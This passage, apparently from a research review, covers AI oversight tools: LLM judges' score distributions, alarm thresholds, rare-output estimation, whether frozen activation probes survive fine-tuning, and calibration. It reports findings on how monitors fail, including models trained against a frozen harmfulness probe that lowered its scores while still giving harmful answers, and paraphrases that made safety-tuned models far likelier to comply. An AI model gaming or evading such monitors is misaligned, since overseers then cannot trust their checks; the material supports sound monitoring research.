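Developers often use a language model as a judge to score answers on a scale, say from 1 to 9. Software usually keeps only the most likely score. It could instead take the mean, $\sum_k k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability of score $k$. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 60 percent chance of a 4, and the remaining 40 percent goes to a 5 for the first answer and a 3 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6.

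Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's mean score with using its most likely score. They tested four tuned models on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. The mean agreed with people more often in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it rarely produces ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B's on 35 percent. In those tied pairs, the mean favored the answer people had ranked higher about 70 percent of the time.

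They also tested having the judge write a short explanation before giving its score. The table covers RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, and the judge scores each answer separately. The spread is the average standard deviation of the score distribution after rescaling scores to between 0 and 1. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Explains first | Spread | Accuracy, most likely score (%) | Accuracy, mean score (%) |
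|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.039 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.103 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.060 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.101 | 72.2 | 79.3 |

The weights stay the same, so this isolates the effect of a narrower distribution, although it doesn't compare base and tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and its score then reflects only that line. If so, some of the uncertainty has moved from the score to the choice of reasoning, and an overseer could recover it by sampling several explanations and averaging the scores. Reasoning can also help, as smaller judges usually did much better with an explanation first when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them.

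### Coarse scores and alarm thresholds

A monitor that raises an alarm above a certain score needs a threshold that flags about as many cases as people can review. Suppose a judge rates 10,000 harmless conversations a day for suspicion, giving 20 of them a 9 and 300 an 8, and the reviewers can read 100. They would get 20 false alarms with a threshold of 9 and 320 with a threshold of 8, so no whole-number threshold comes close to 100. With mean scores, the developer could rank the 300 conversations rated 8 and send reviewers the 80 most suspicious, along with the 20 rated 9.

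Semantic entropy has the same problem when many questions have samples that all agree in meaning. Those questions all score exactly zero, so a threshold flags either all of them or none.

Sharpening pushes mean scores toward whole numbers. A conversation with a 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 9 has a mean of 8.4, and cubing the probabilities lowers it to 8.23. If the developer had set the alarm threshold at 8.3 before tuning the judge, this conversation would no longer trigger the alarm. The scores may still rank conversations just as well, but the developer has to reset the threshold after every round of tuning.

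Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *TrustJudge* that a coarse scale can hide information. They checked whether a judge's scores for two answers agreed with its verdict when it compared the answers directly. With Llama 3.1 70B on a five-point scale, the scores and verdict conflicted in 23.3 percent of pairs. Asking for scores out of 100 and taking the mean reduced this to 14.9 percent. A finer scale isn't always better, though. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five score ranges with 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range was best at least once.

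### Estimating rare outputs

An auditor who samples repeatedly will almost never see an output whose probability is far below one divided by the number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an auditor who sees nothing can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. The difference matters at scale. If a service handles a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it will produce about one a day.

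If an auditor can write down the exact output they are worried about, they can compute its probability from the model's log-probabilities in a single run, however small that probability is. But this leaves out every other wording of the same harmful content, so it can greatly underestimate how likely the model is to produce that content.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict how a model will behave on far more requests than the developer can test. They found that the negative log-probability of the output for the most dangerous request falls roughly as a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a $10^{-3}$ chance. The negative log-probability, in base 10, has halved from 6 to 3. If it halves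 with every further factor of ten, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests has a $10^{-1.5}$ chance, or 3 percent, and the most dangerous of 100,000 has an 18 percent chance.

This method can still work after sharpening. If tuning tripled all the log-probabilities, the exponents would become 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25, which still halve at each step. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a 0.6 percent chance. An auditor who sampled the first 1,000 requests would see nothing before or after tuning, but one with log-probabilities could make the forecast in both cases.

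When Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86 percent of their forecasts extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, but their main results pool all four, so those results don't show whether tuning made forecasts less accurate. The method also relies on future requests resembling the ones tested, and attackers have good reason to send different ones.

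### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates a rare output's probability by drawing samples from a second model that produces it more often. If $p$ is the model under test, $q$ is the second model and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \text{ drawn from } q$$

Suppose D is the harmful answer, with a probability of 0.00054 after cubing and 0.20 under the second model. About 20 of 100 samples from the second model will be D, and each counts as 0.00054/0.20, or 0.0027, of an occurrence. These add up to 0.054, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.00054, with a standard error of about 20 percent of that value. Sampling the cubed model directly would take about 46,500 attempts to reach the same precision.

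Real answers are long and varied, so the gain is smaller. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the second model by adding a steering vector to the tested model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They kept the two models close by mixing their token probabilities, or by letting the steered model write only the start of an answer. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from direct sampling. Adding the steering vector requires access to the weights, so an outside auditor usually couldn't use the method.

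Wu and Hilton studied a related problem, rare inputs. They fed random text to models with one to four layers and estimated the probability, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, that the model would rank a particular token most likely. Because the models always choose their most likely token, any sharpening that preserves the tokens' ranking leaves these probabilities unchanged. Importance sampling over inputs worked best, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the token. Their alternative splits the final activations from $n$ inputs into two parts and recombines the parts into $n^2$ artificial cases.

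Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that searching for inputs that trigger a rare event often finds none and gives an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high. They break the rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a one-in-a-million event. This method was less biased than recombination in two of their three small models. An auditor who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm might still prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate.

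### Does tuning remove the tail?

A softmax gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so what matters in practice is how small the probability of a harmful answer becomes. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests without disguising them. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely token, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

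| Model | Most likely tokens (%) | At least one in 10,000 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model never produced one. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge made fewer such mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

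Repeated sampling still produced harmful answers from all five models. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much safety training reduced the probability of such answers. Olmo 3 gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts for 82 percent of requests. For each of those requests, the probability of a harmful answer on a single attempt is very likely below 0.0003, but it may not be zero.

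A low probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is also weak evidence about other wordings. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without asking it to defeat the safety training, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective paraphrase.

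## Do activation probes built before tuning work after it?

Researchers looking for hidden knowledge usually refit their probes after tuning, but a developer who uses a probe as a monitor may train it once and leave it unchanged. That probe reads a fixed direction in the activations, so it can fail if tuning moves the information to a different one.

### Turns and shifts

A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, where training the probe sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The score changes only when $x$ moves along $w$.

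Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds of equal spread, and $w$ points from the center of one to the center of the other. If tuning turns the line between the centers by an angle θ, only a share cos θ of the distance between them still lies along $w$. The frozen probe's d′, the rescaled AUC that Laubrock used, shrinks by the same factor:

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d' \cos\theta$$

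The table gives the resulting AUC for probes that start at 0.90 and 0.99. A newly fitted probe would keep the starting AUC at every angle.

| Turn | Separation kept | AUC, starting at 0.90 | AUC, starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A 30-degree turn therefore lowers AUC only slightly. The first probe loses 0.05 of AUC at 36 degrees, and the second loses that much at a larger angle because it separates the classes more widely to begin with.

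Tuning can also shift the scores of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. Suppose harmful requests score +1 on average and harmless ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags every request that scores above 0. It catches 84 percent of harmful requests. If tuning lowers every score by 2, it catches only 16 percent, although the AUC is still 0.92. An overseer who checks only the AUC would miss this failure, but lowering the threshold by 2 would fix it.

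### Twelve updates to two chat models

The broadest test of frozen probes comes from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The study used two models that had already been tuned for chat, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained probes for four properties:

- whether a request is harmful
- whether a text contains personal information
- whether a situation is high-stakes, using artificial examples built from templates
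- whether a request is one the model should refuse, using XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the old probes on the new activations. Five updates compressed the model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, and the other seven fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each of the 2,520 test cells combines a model, a property, an update, one of six layers and one of five random subsamples of the training data.

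| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 (%) | AUC ended below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Compression of weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Compression of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| Adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
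| Adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behavior and seems to leave its activations largely unchanged too, but fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve either.

The evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight adapters; the merged adapters are copies of the separate ones. The last row covers only safety training, while the two rows above it also include general instructions and privacy training. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the training data rather than the 4-bit model.

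How well a frozen probe worked after tuning depended as much on the property it was probing for as on the update. The last column of the next table shows the share of separation that the frozen probe kept. These values are approximate because they are estimated by converting the median AUCs to d′.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 (%) | Separation kept (%) |
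|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1 | 69 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9 | 88 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0 | 88 |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9 | 92 |

The probes in the last three rows kept similar shares of their separation, so much of the difference among their rates of large drops (fourth column) comes from how close each probe's AUC was to 1 at the start. The privacy probes kept a smaller share, and their rate was seven times that of the refusal probes. These rates include the compressed models, where large drops were very rare. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82 percent of the privacy cells had a large drop. One of the three adapter datasets trained the models to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the activations that the privacy probe reads.

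A small change in AUC can matter when a monitor has to keep false alarms rare. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of negative examples trigger an alarm, the share of true cases that the high-stakes probes caught fell by 12 percentage points in the median cell, although their AUC fell by only 0.014.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. For a kind of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model absent from its training data, it had little advantage over such tables. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which probes to retest first, but not to skip the retest.

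### Repairing a stale probe

If tuning has only moved the information, a newly fitted probe should work about as well as the old one did before tuning. Duan fitted new probes in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC.

Unlike refitting, realignment doesn't need labeled examples. The developer runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The developer then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells that Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

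A repair required recovering only half of the lost AUC, but on average the recovery was nearly complete. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before tuning. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on having the right pairs. An overseer therefore needs access to the activations of both models.

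In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace texts. The performance of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored it in every case. Such a map also worked between models trained from different random starting weights.

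Dingeto then tested how simple the map could be. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions. Rotation alone therefore doesn't describe how tuning changed these models' activations, even though the information survived.

In another of Dingeto's experiments, training did destroy information. It pushed the activations toward reconstructions that kept only part of their content, and newly fitted probes then failed too. If both the old probe and a new one fail, an overseer should suspect that the model has lost the information or encodes it in a way a linear probe can't read.

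### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reported a much more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate the safe prompts in XSTest from the unsafe ones. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of each base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger R1 model.

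The safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The geometry explains part of this. The angles in the distilled models predict that a frozen probe would keep 82 to 86 percent of the separation available to a new probe, and the frozen probes kept 88 to 98 percent. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe doesn't read. Distillation also turned 38 other directions, which Tsatsos built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the turning wasn't specific to safety.

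The tuned models were also slightly easier to probe than the base models, which hides some of the performance lost by keeping an old probe. On OR-Bench, the probe trained on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model had an AUC of 0.702 on that model and about 0.755 on the chat model, but a new probe trained on the chat model reached 0.815. An overseer who kept the old probe would have seen its AUC rise without learning that a new probe would do better.

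The thresholds were less stable than the AUCs. At the default thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. This pattern is consistent with distillation raising the scores while largely preserving their order.

It is less clear what the probes detect. On XSTest, a classifier that uses only the text of a prompt had an AUC of 0.728, while the base-model probes scored well above it, from 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored from 0.669 to 0.840, with the Llama probe only 0.03 ahead of the classifier. If a probe partly detects alarming words, it is less surprising that it still works after tuning, because the tuned model also has to represent the words of its prompt.

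Some probes for other properties also carry over from base to tuned models. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict a base model's answers about occupations and other subjects. For many attributes, the same probes predicted what the tuned model would answer once a jailbreak had overcome its refusal. Laubrock's probes for AI authorship also carried over well when applied to the tokens of the text. However, Du and colleagues found that a base model's refusal direction had little effect in its tuned version.

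### Why the results differ

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Tuning | Small adapters | Large-scale distillation or chat tuning |
| Properties | Four | Unsafe requests only |
| Where the probe reads | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last eight tokens of plain text |
| Layers | Six, all counted | The best one, chosen on training data |

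Duan's and Tsatsos's results are closest for refusal probes, where both studies used the same XSTest contrast. These were Duan's best-performing probes, with a median drop of 0.005. Most of Duan's large drops involved privacy or a different collection of harmful requests, so differences in the property probed and the prompts used probably explain much of the disagreement.

The amount of tuning can't explain it, since Tsatsos's successors went through far more training than Duan's. The choice of layer doesn't either, because when Tsatsos tested every layer with a simpler probe, the largest loss was 0.030.

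Where the probe reads is a more likely cause. The last token of a chat prompt comes just before the reply, so its activations include the model's preparation for answering, which tuning is meant to change. Laubrock found more damage at the last token than in the text itself. In a check of 12 cells, Duan also found a difference by position: probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. Tsatsos may have avoided the most heavily altered activations by averaging over plain text, but a monitor on a deployed chat model must handle the chat format.

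There is some evidence that the starting model matters too. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents to make them believe in invented things. They fitted probes to Qwen3-14B, a chat model, to separate statements about real and fictional things. After they fine-tuned that model directly, the frozen probes' average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When they instead trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model, the AUC fell only to 0.75. In Llama 3.3 70B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 with either method, even after further training. Part of the drop in Qwen3-14B may reflect the intended change in belief rather than a loss of probe accuracy.

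No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Tsatsos's result is good evidence that a probe for unsafe requests can still work after a major change of model, but a developer can't assume that a privacy probe will too.

### Reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had barely changed, with an average cosine similarity to the base model's of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes, and warned against generalizing from them to reinforcement learning as a whole.

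Another study suggests that light reinforcement learning often has a small internal effect. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, recorded which internal features of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model tend to be active together, and measured how much training changed the strongest links. They compared each change with the difference between repeated runs of the same recipe. On their scale from 0 to 1, supervised fine-tuning changed these links by 0.057 to 0.062, while repeated runs differed by only 0.034 to 0.038. DPO changed them by about as much as its repeated runs differed. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on its task, but had no effect on the links that the researchers could distinguish from run-to-run variation.

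They didn't test any probes, and a small overall change to a model could still affect the one direction a probe reads. Longer reinforcement learning may also change a model more. But a developer with time to recheck only some probes should probably start with those used on models that have been through supervised fine-tuning.

### When the probe is part of the training

Ordinary tuning changes activations without optimizing for the probe's score. If developers use that score as a training signal, training can lower it by changing the model's activations without changing its behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with harmfulness probes on two models (7 and 8 billion parameters) that mostly complied with harmful requests, and with dishonesty probes on Qwen3-14B.

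When the harmfulness probe stayed frozen, its training loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had both fallen, until the harmful ones were below the threshold. The two groups were still separable, so the change was mainly a shift in scores.

The researchers also tried updating the probe after every training step, and it turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original. This doesn't prove that the underlying representation turned as far, because two probes can have different weights and still separate the same examples.

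With either method, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the property. The table shows the new probe's AUC on held-out examples after training against a continuously updated linear probe.

| Model and property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Training against a more complex, nonlinear detector lowered the harmfulness figures slightly more, to 0.85 and 0.87. An overseer who keeps some labeled examples out of training can therefore fit a new probe afterwards and check what the frozen probe now misses. The training probe's score is not evidence of success, because the model can satisfy that probe while still giving harmful answers.

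The new probes may partly detect words too. In one example, the trained Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless recipe for a "bomb dish". A newly fitted probe gave the answer a low average score for harmfulness, but its highest scores were on the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. A keyword filter would also flag that word, so an overseer should check that the new probe does better than a classifier that uses only the text.

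## Which training choices keep the information?

If the four probabilities in the running example are also the chances that each answer is right, a reward for right answers favors always giving A, while a proper scoring rule favors the true probabilities. The two most common proper scoring rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the outcome (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). The logarithmic score is the negative log-probability of the right answer. Lower is better for both.

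| Model's distribution | Average reward for right answers | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.565 | 1.49 |
| Cubed | 0.574 | 0.718 | 2.37 |
| Always A | 0.600 | 0.800 | Infinite |

With true probabilities $p$ and model probabilities $q$, the expected scores are

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

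In each formula only one term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The developer doesn't need to know $p$, because scoring the model on one outcome after another produces these averages.

The same idea works for confidence that a model states in words. Suppose the model gives one answer with a stated confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a reward of $-(c-y)^2$ alone, training would favor hopeless answers with low stated confidence. A model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right averages −0.24 when it answers A and states 60 percent, but −0.0475 when it answers D and states 5 percent. Adding a point for a right answer fixes this, because the reward $y - (c-y)^2$ averages $p^2$ for an honest model, which is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for D. The logarithmic score is less safe here, because with natural logarithms and the same extra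 point, A averages −0.07, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence near zero averages about 0.

A model could state a calibrated confidence and still put nearly all of its output probability on A, so the overseer wouldn't see B, C or D.

Calibration is also a different goal from keeping the base model's distribution. If tuning teaches a model enough that A is right 93 percent of the time, a calibrated model should give A a probability of 0.93, even if the base model gave it 0.60. Raising entropy achieves neither goal by itself, since entropy is highest when all four answers get 0.25.

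### Rewards for honest confidence

In ordinary RLHF, part of the problem is that the reward model can favor responses that state more confidence, even when they are bad. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in the confidence score at the end. One reward model scored the more confident version higher in 97 percent of pairs when the response was good, and in 87 percent when it was bad.

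They propose two changes to PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO-M trains the reward model further on such pairs, so that high confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers that of a bad one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and $w$ is 2. Neither method needs labels showing which answers are right.

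PPO-C's formula is not a proper scoring rule, because the reward is linear in the stated confidence $c$. Suppose right answers earn 1 more than the running average and wrong ones 1 less. A model that is right 60 percent of the time then gains $0.4\,(c - 0.5)$ on average, which is largest at $c = 1$. In theory, training should push stated confidence to one end of the scale. PPO-M compares only high scores with low ones, so it also gives the model no reason to state 60 percent.

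Both methods nevertheless improved calibration. Leng and colleagues tested them on two models and six datasets, with and without written reasoning, which gives 48 comparisons with ordinary PPO. Calibration error fell in 47 of them. AUC, which matters more for a monitor that chooses answers for review, rose in 29 and fell in 19. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PPO-M cut a Llama model's calibration error from 0.068 to 0.027, but its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. These results don't support the paper's description of higher AUC as a consistent benefit.

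A version for DPO did better. In a Mistral model, it raised the AUC in all 12 comparisons with ordinary DPO, for example from 0.53 to 0.72 on GSM8K with written reasoning.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used a reward with no outside information at all. A model wrote ten solutions to each question, and the researchers trained it to favor those whose answer tokens were furthest ahead of the runners-up. This sounds like a recipe for overconfidence, but confident solutions are also more often right, so accuracy can catch up with confidence. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 54.5 to 61.1 percent and the calibration error fell from 0.251 to 0.196. For Gemma 2 on GSM8K, the error barely moved, from 0.122 to 0.125. Because the reward never checks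 an answer, it can't correct a mistake that the model makes confidently.

### Going back to cross-entropy

Cross-entropy on the right answer is the logarithmic score, so supervised fine-tuning after preference tuning should restore calibration, at least on similar questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-tuned models on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table compares the resulting calibration errors with those after temperature scaling, which changes only the temperature.

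| Model | Top answer, before | Temperature | Fine-tuned | All options, before | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

In every model, fine-tuning gave better confidence estimates for the top answer, while temperature scaling gave better probabilities across all four options. An auditor who cares about D would therefore do better here with temperature scaling, which also takes less compute. But on questions from an exam that neither method had used for fitting, fine-tuning had the lower error across all options in three of the four models. It also raised accuracy on the original kinds of question by 1 to 4 percentage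 points.

Training harder for accuracy made calibration worse. In a second version, the loss also covered the text of the questions, and an extra term penalized miscalibration. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points, but the top-answer calibration error ended between 0.047 and 0.099. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A developer can improve calibration without giving up accuracy until the model passes that threshold, after which some calibration error is unavoidable. They also show that calibration can't be the only goal, because a model trained on the calibration term alone drifted toward random guessing, with 25 percent accuracy and almost no calibration error.

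Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three kinds of training on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The figures are averages over seven tasks.

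| Further training | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to Xie and colleagues' abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. But in their table, calibration error fell after both, and AUC fell only after DPO. They attribute the lower errors to higher accuracy. That could explain most of GRPO's improvement, but DPO's error fell by 0.046 while its accuracy rose by only 0.031.

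The evidence that supervised fine-tuning repairs confidence is stronger. For the open-ended tasks, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. Training on GSM8K's original solutions lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice in judging answers. He et al. found that supervised fine-tuning on one task could leave a model overconfident on another, so a developer should check that the repair holds on new kinds of questions.

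Xie and colleagues also tested the confidences in a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, nearly all confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent. After the repair, the same change increased it from 2 to 84 percent. When the system looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, accuracy improved by similar amounts before and after the repair (7.9 and 8.3 points). The repair mainly gave control over how many cases the threshold flagged, which a monitor with a fixed number of human reviewers needs.

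### Objectives that keep alternatives

A heavier KL penalty keeps more of the reference model's alternatives, but the model also learns less of what developers are trying to teach. In the earlier example where B earned a reward 0.1 higher than the other answers, a penalty weight β of 1 barely raised B's probability, while 0.01 reduced D's to almost zero.

Reversing the divergence makes the trade-off less severe. With a forward penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the optimum is

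$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.01, B now has a probability of 0.927 and D about 0.005. An auditor would expect to see D once in about 205 samples, instead of once in 110,000, and the average reward would fall only from 0.100 to 0.093. As with the ordinary penalty, though, A is still 12 times as likely as D.

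Developers can also control entropy separately. The usual penalty combines a reward for entropy with a reward for answers that are likely under the reference model. If these have weights τ and β, and raters' typicality bias has strength α, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{(\beta+\alpha)/\tau}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\tau}$$

The ordinary penalty sets τ equal to β, which gave an exponent of 3 in the earlier example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Raising τ to 0.3 brings the exponent back to 1, so equally good answers keep their original ratios. It also cuts the true reward's weight in the exponent to a third, and the developer has to know α to choose the right τ. At τ = 0.6, the output distribution would have higher entropy, but D's probability would rise to 0.12, more than twice its base-model value, without anything the model learned to justify the change.

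Inverse probability scaling changes the reward itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the size of each answer's update depends on its current probability, which is how A could squeeze out C when both were right. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. In the simplest case, the logits then change by

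$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\Bigl(r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k\Bigr)$$

When A and C are both correct, a first step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.20 and raises C's by 0.80, whereas the ordinary update favored A. Training converges when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, with A and C at 0.5 each.

So this method doesn't keep the base model's six-to-one ratio between A and C. An overseer could see from the new distribution that both answers pass the test, but not that one of them used to be unusual.

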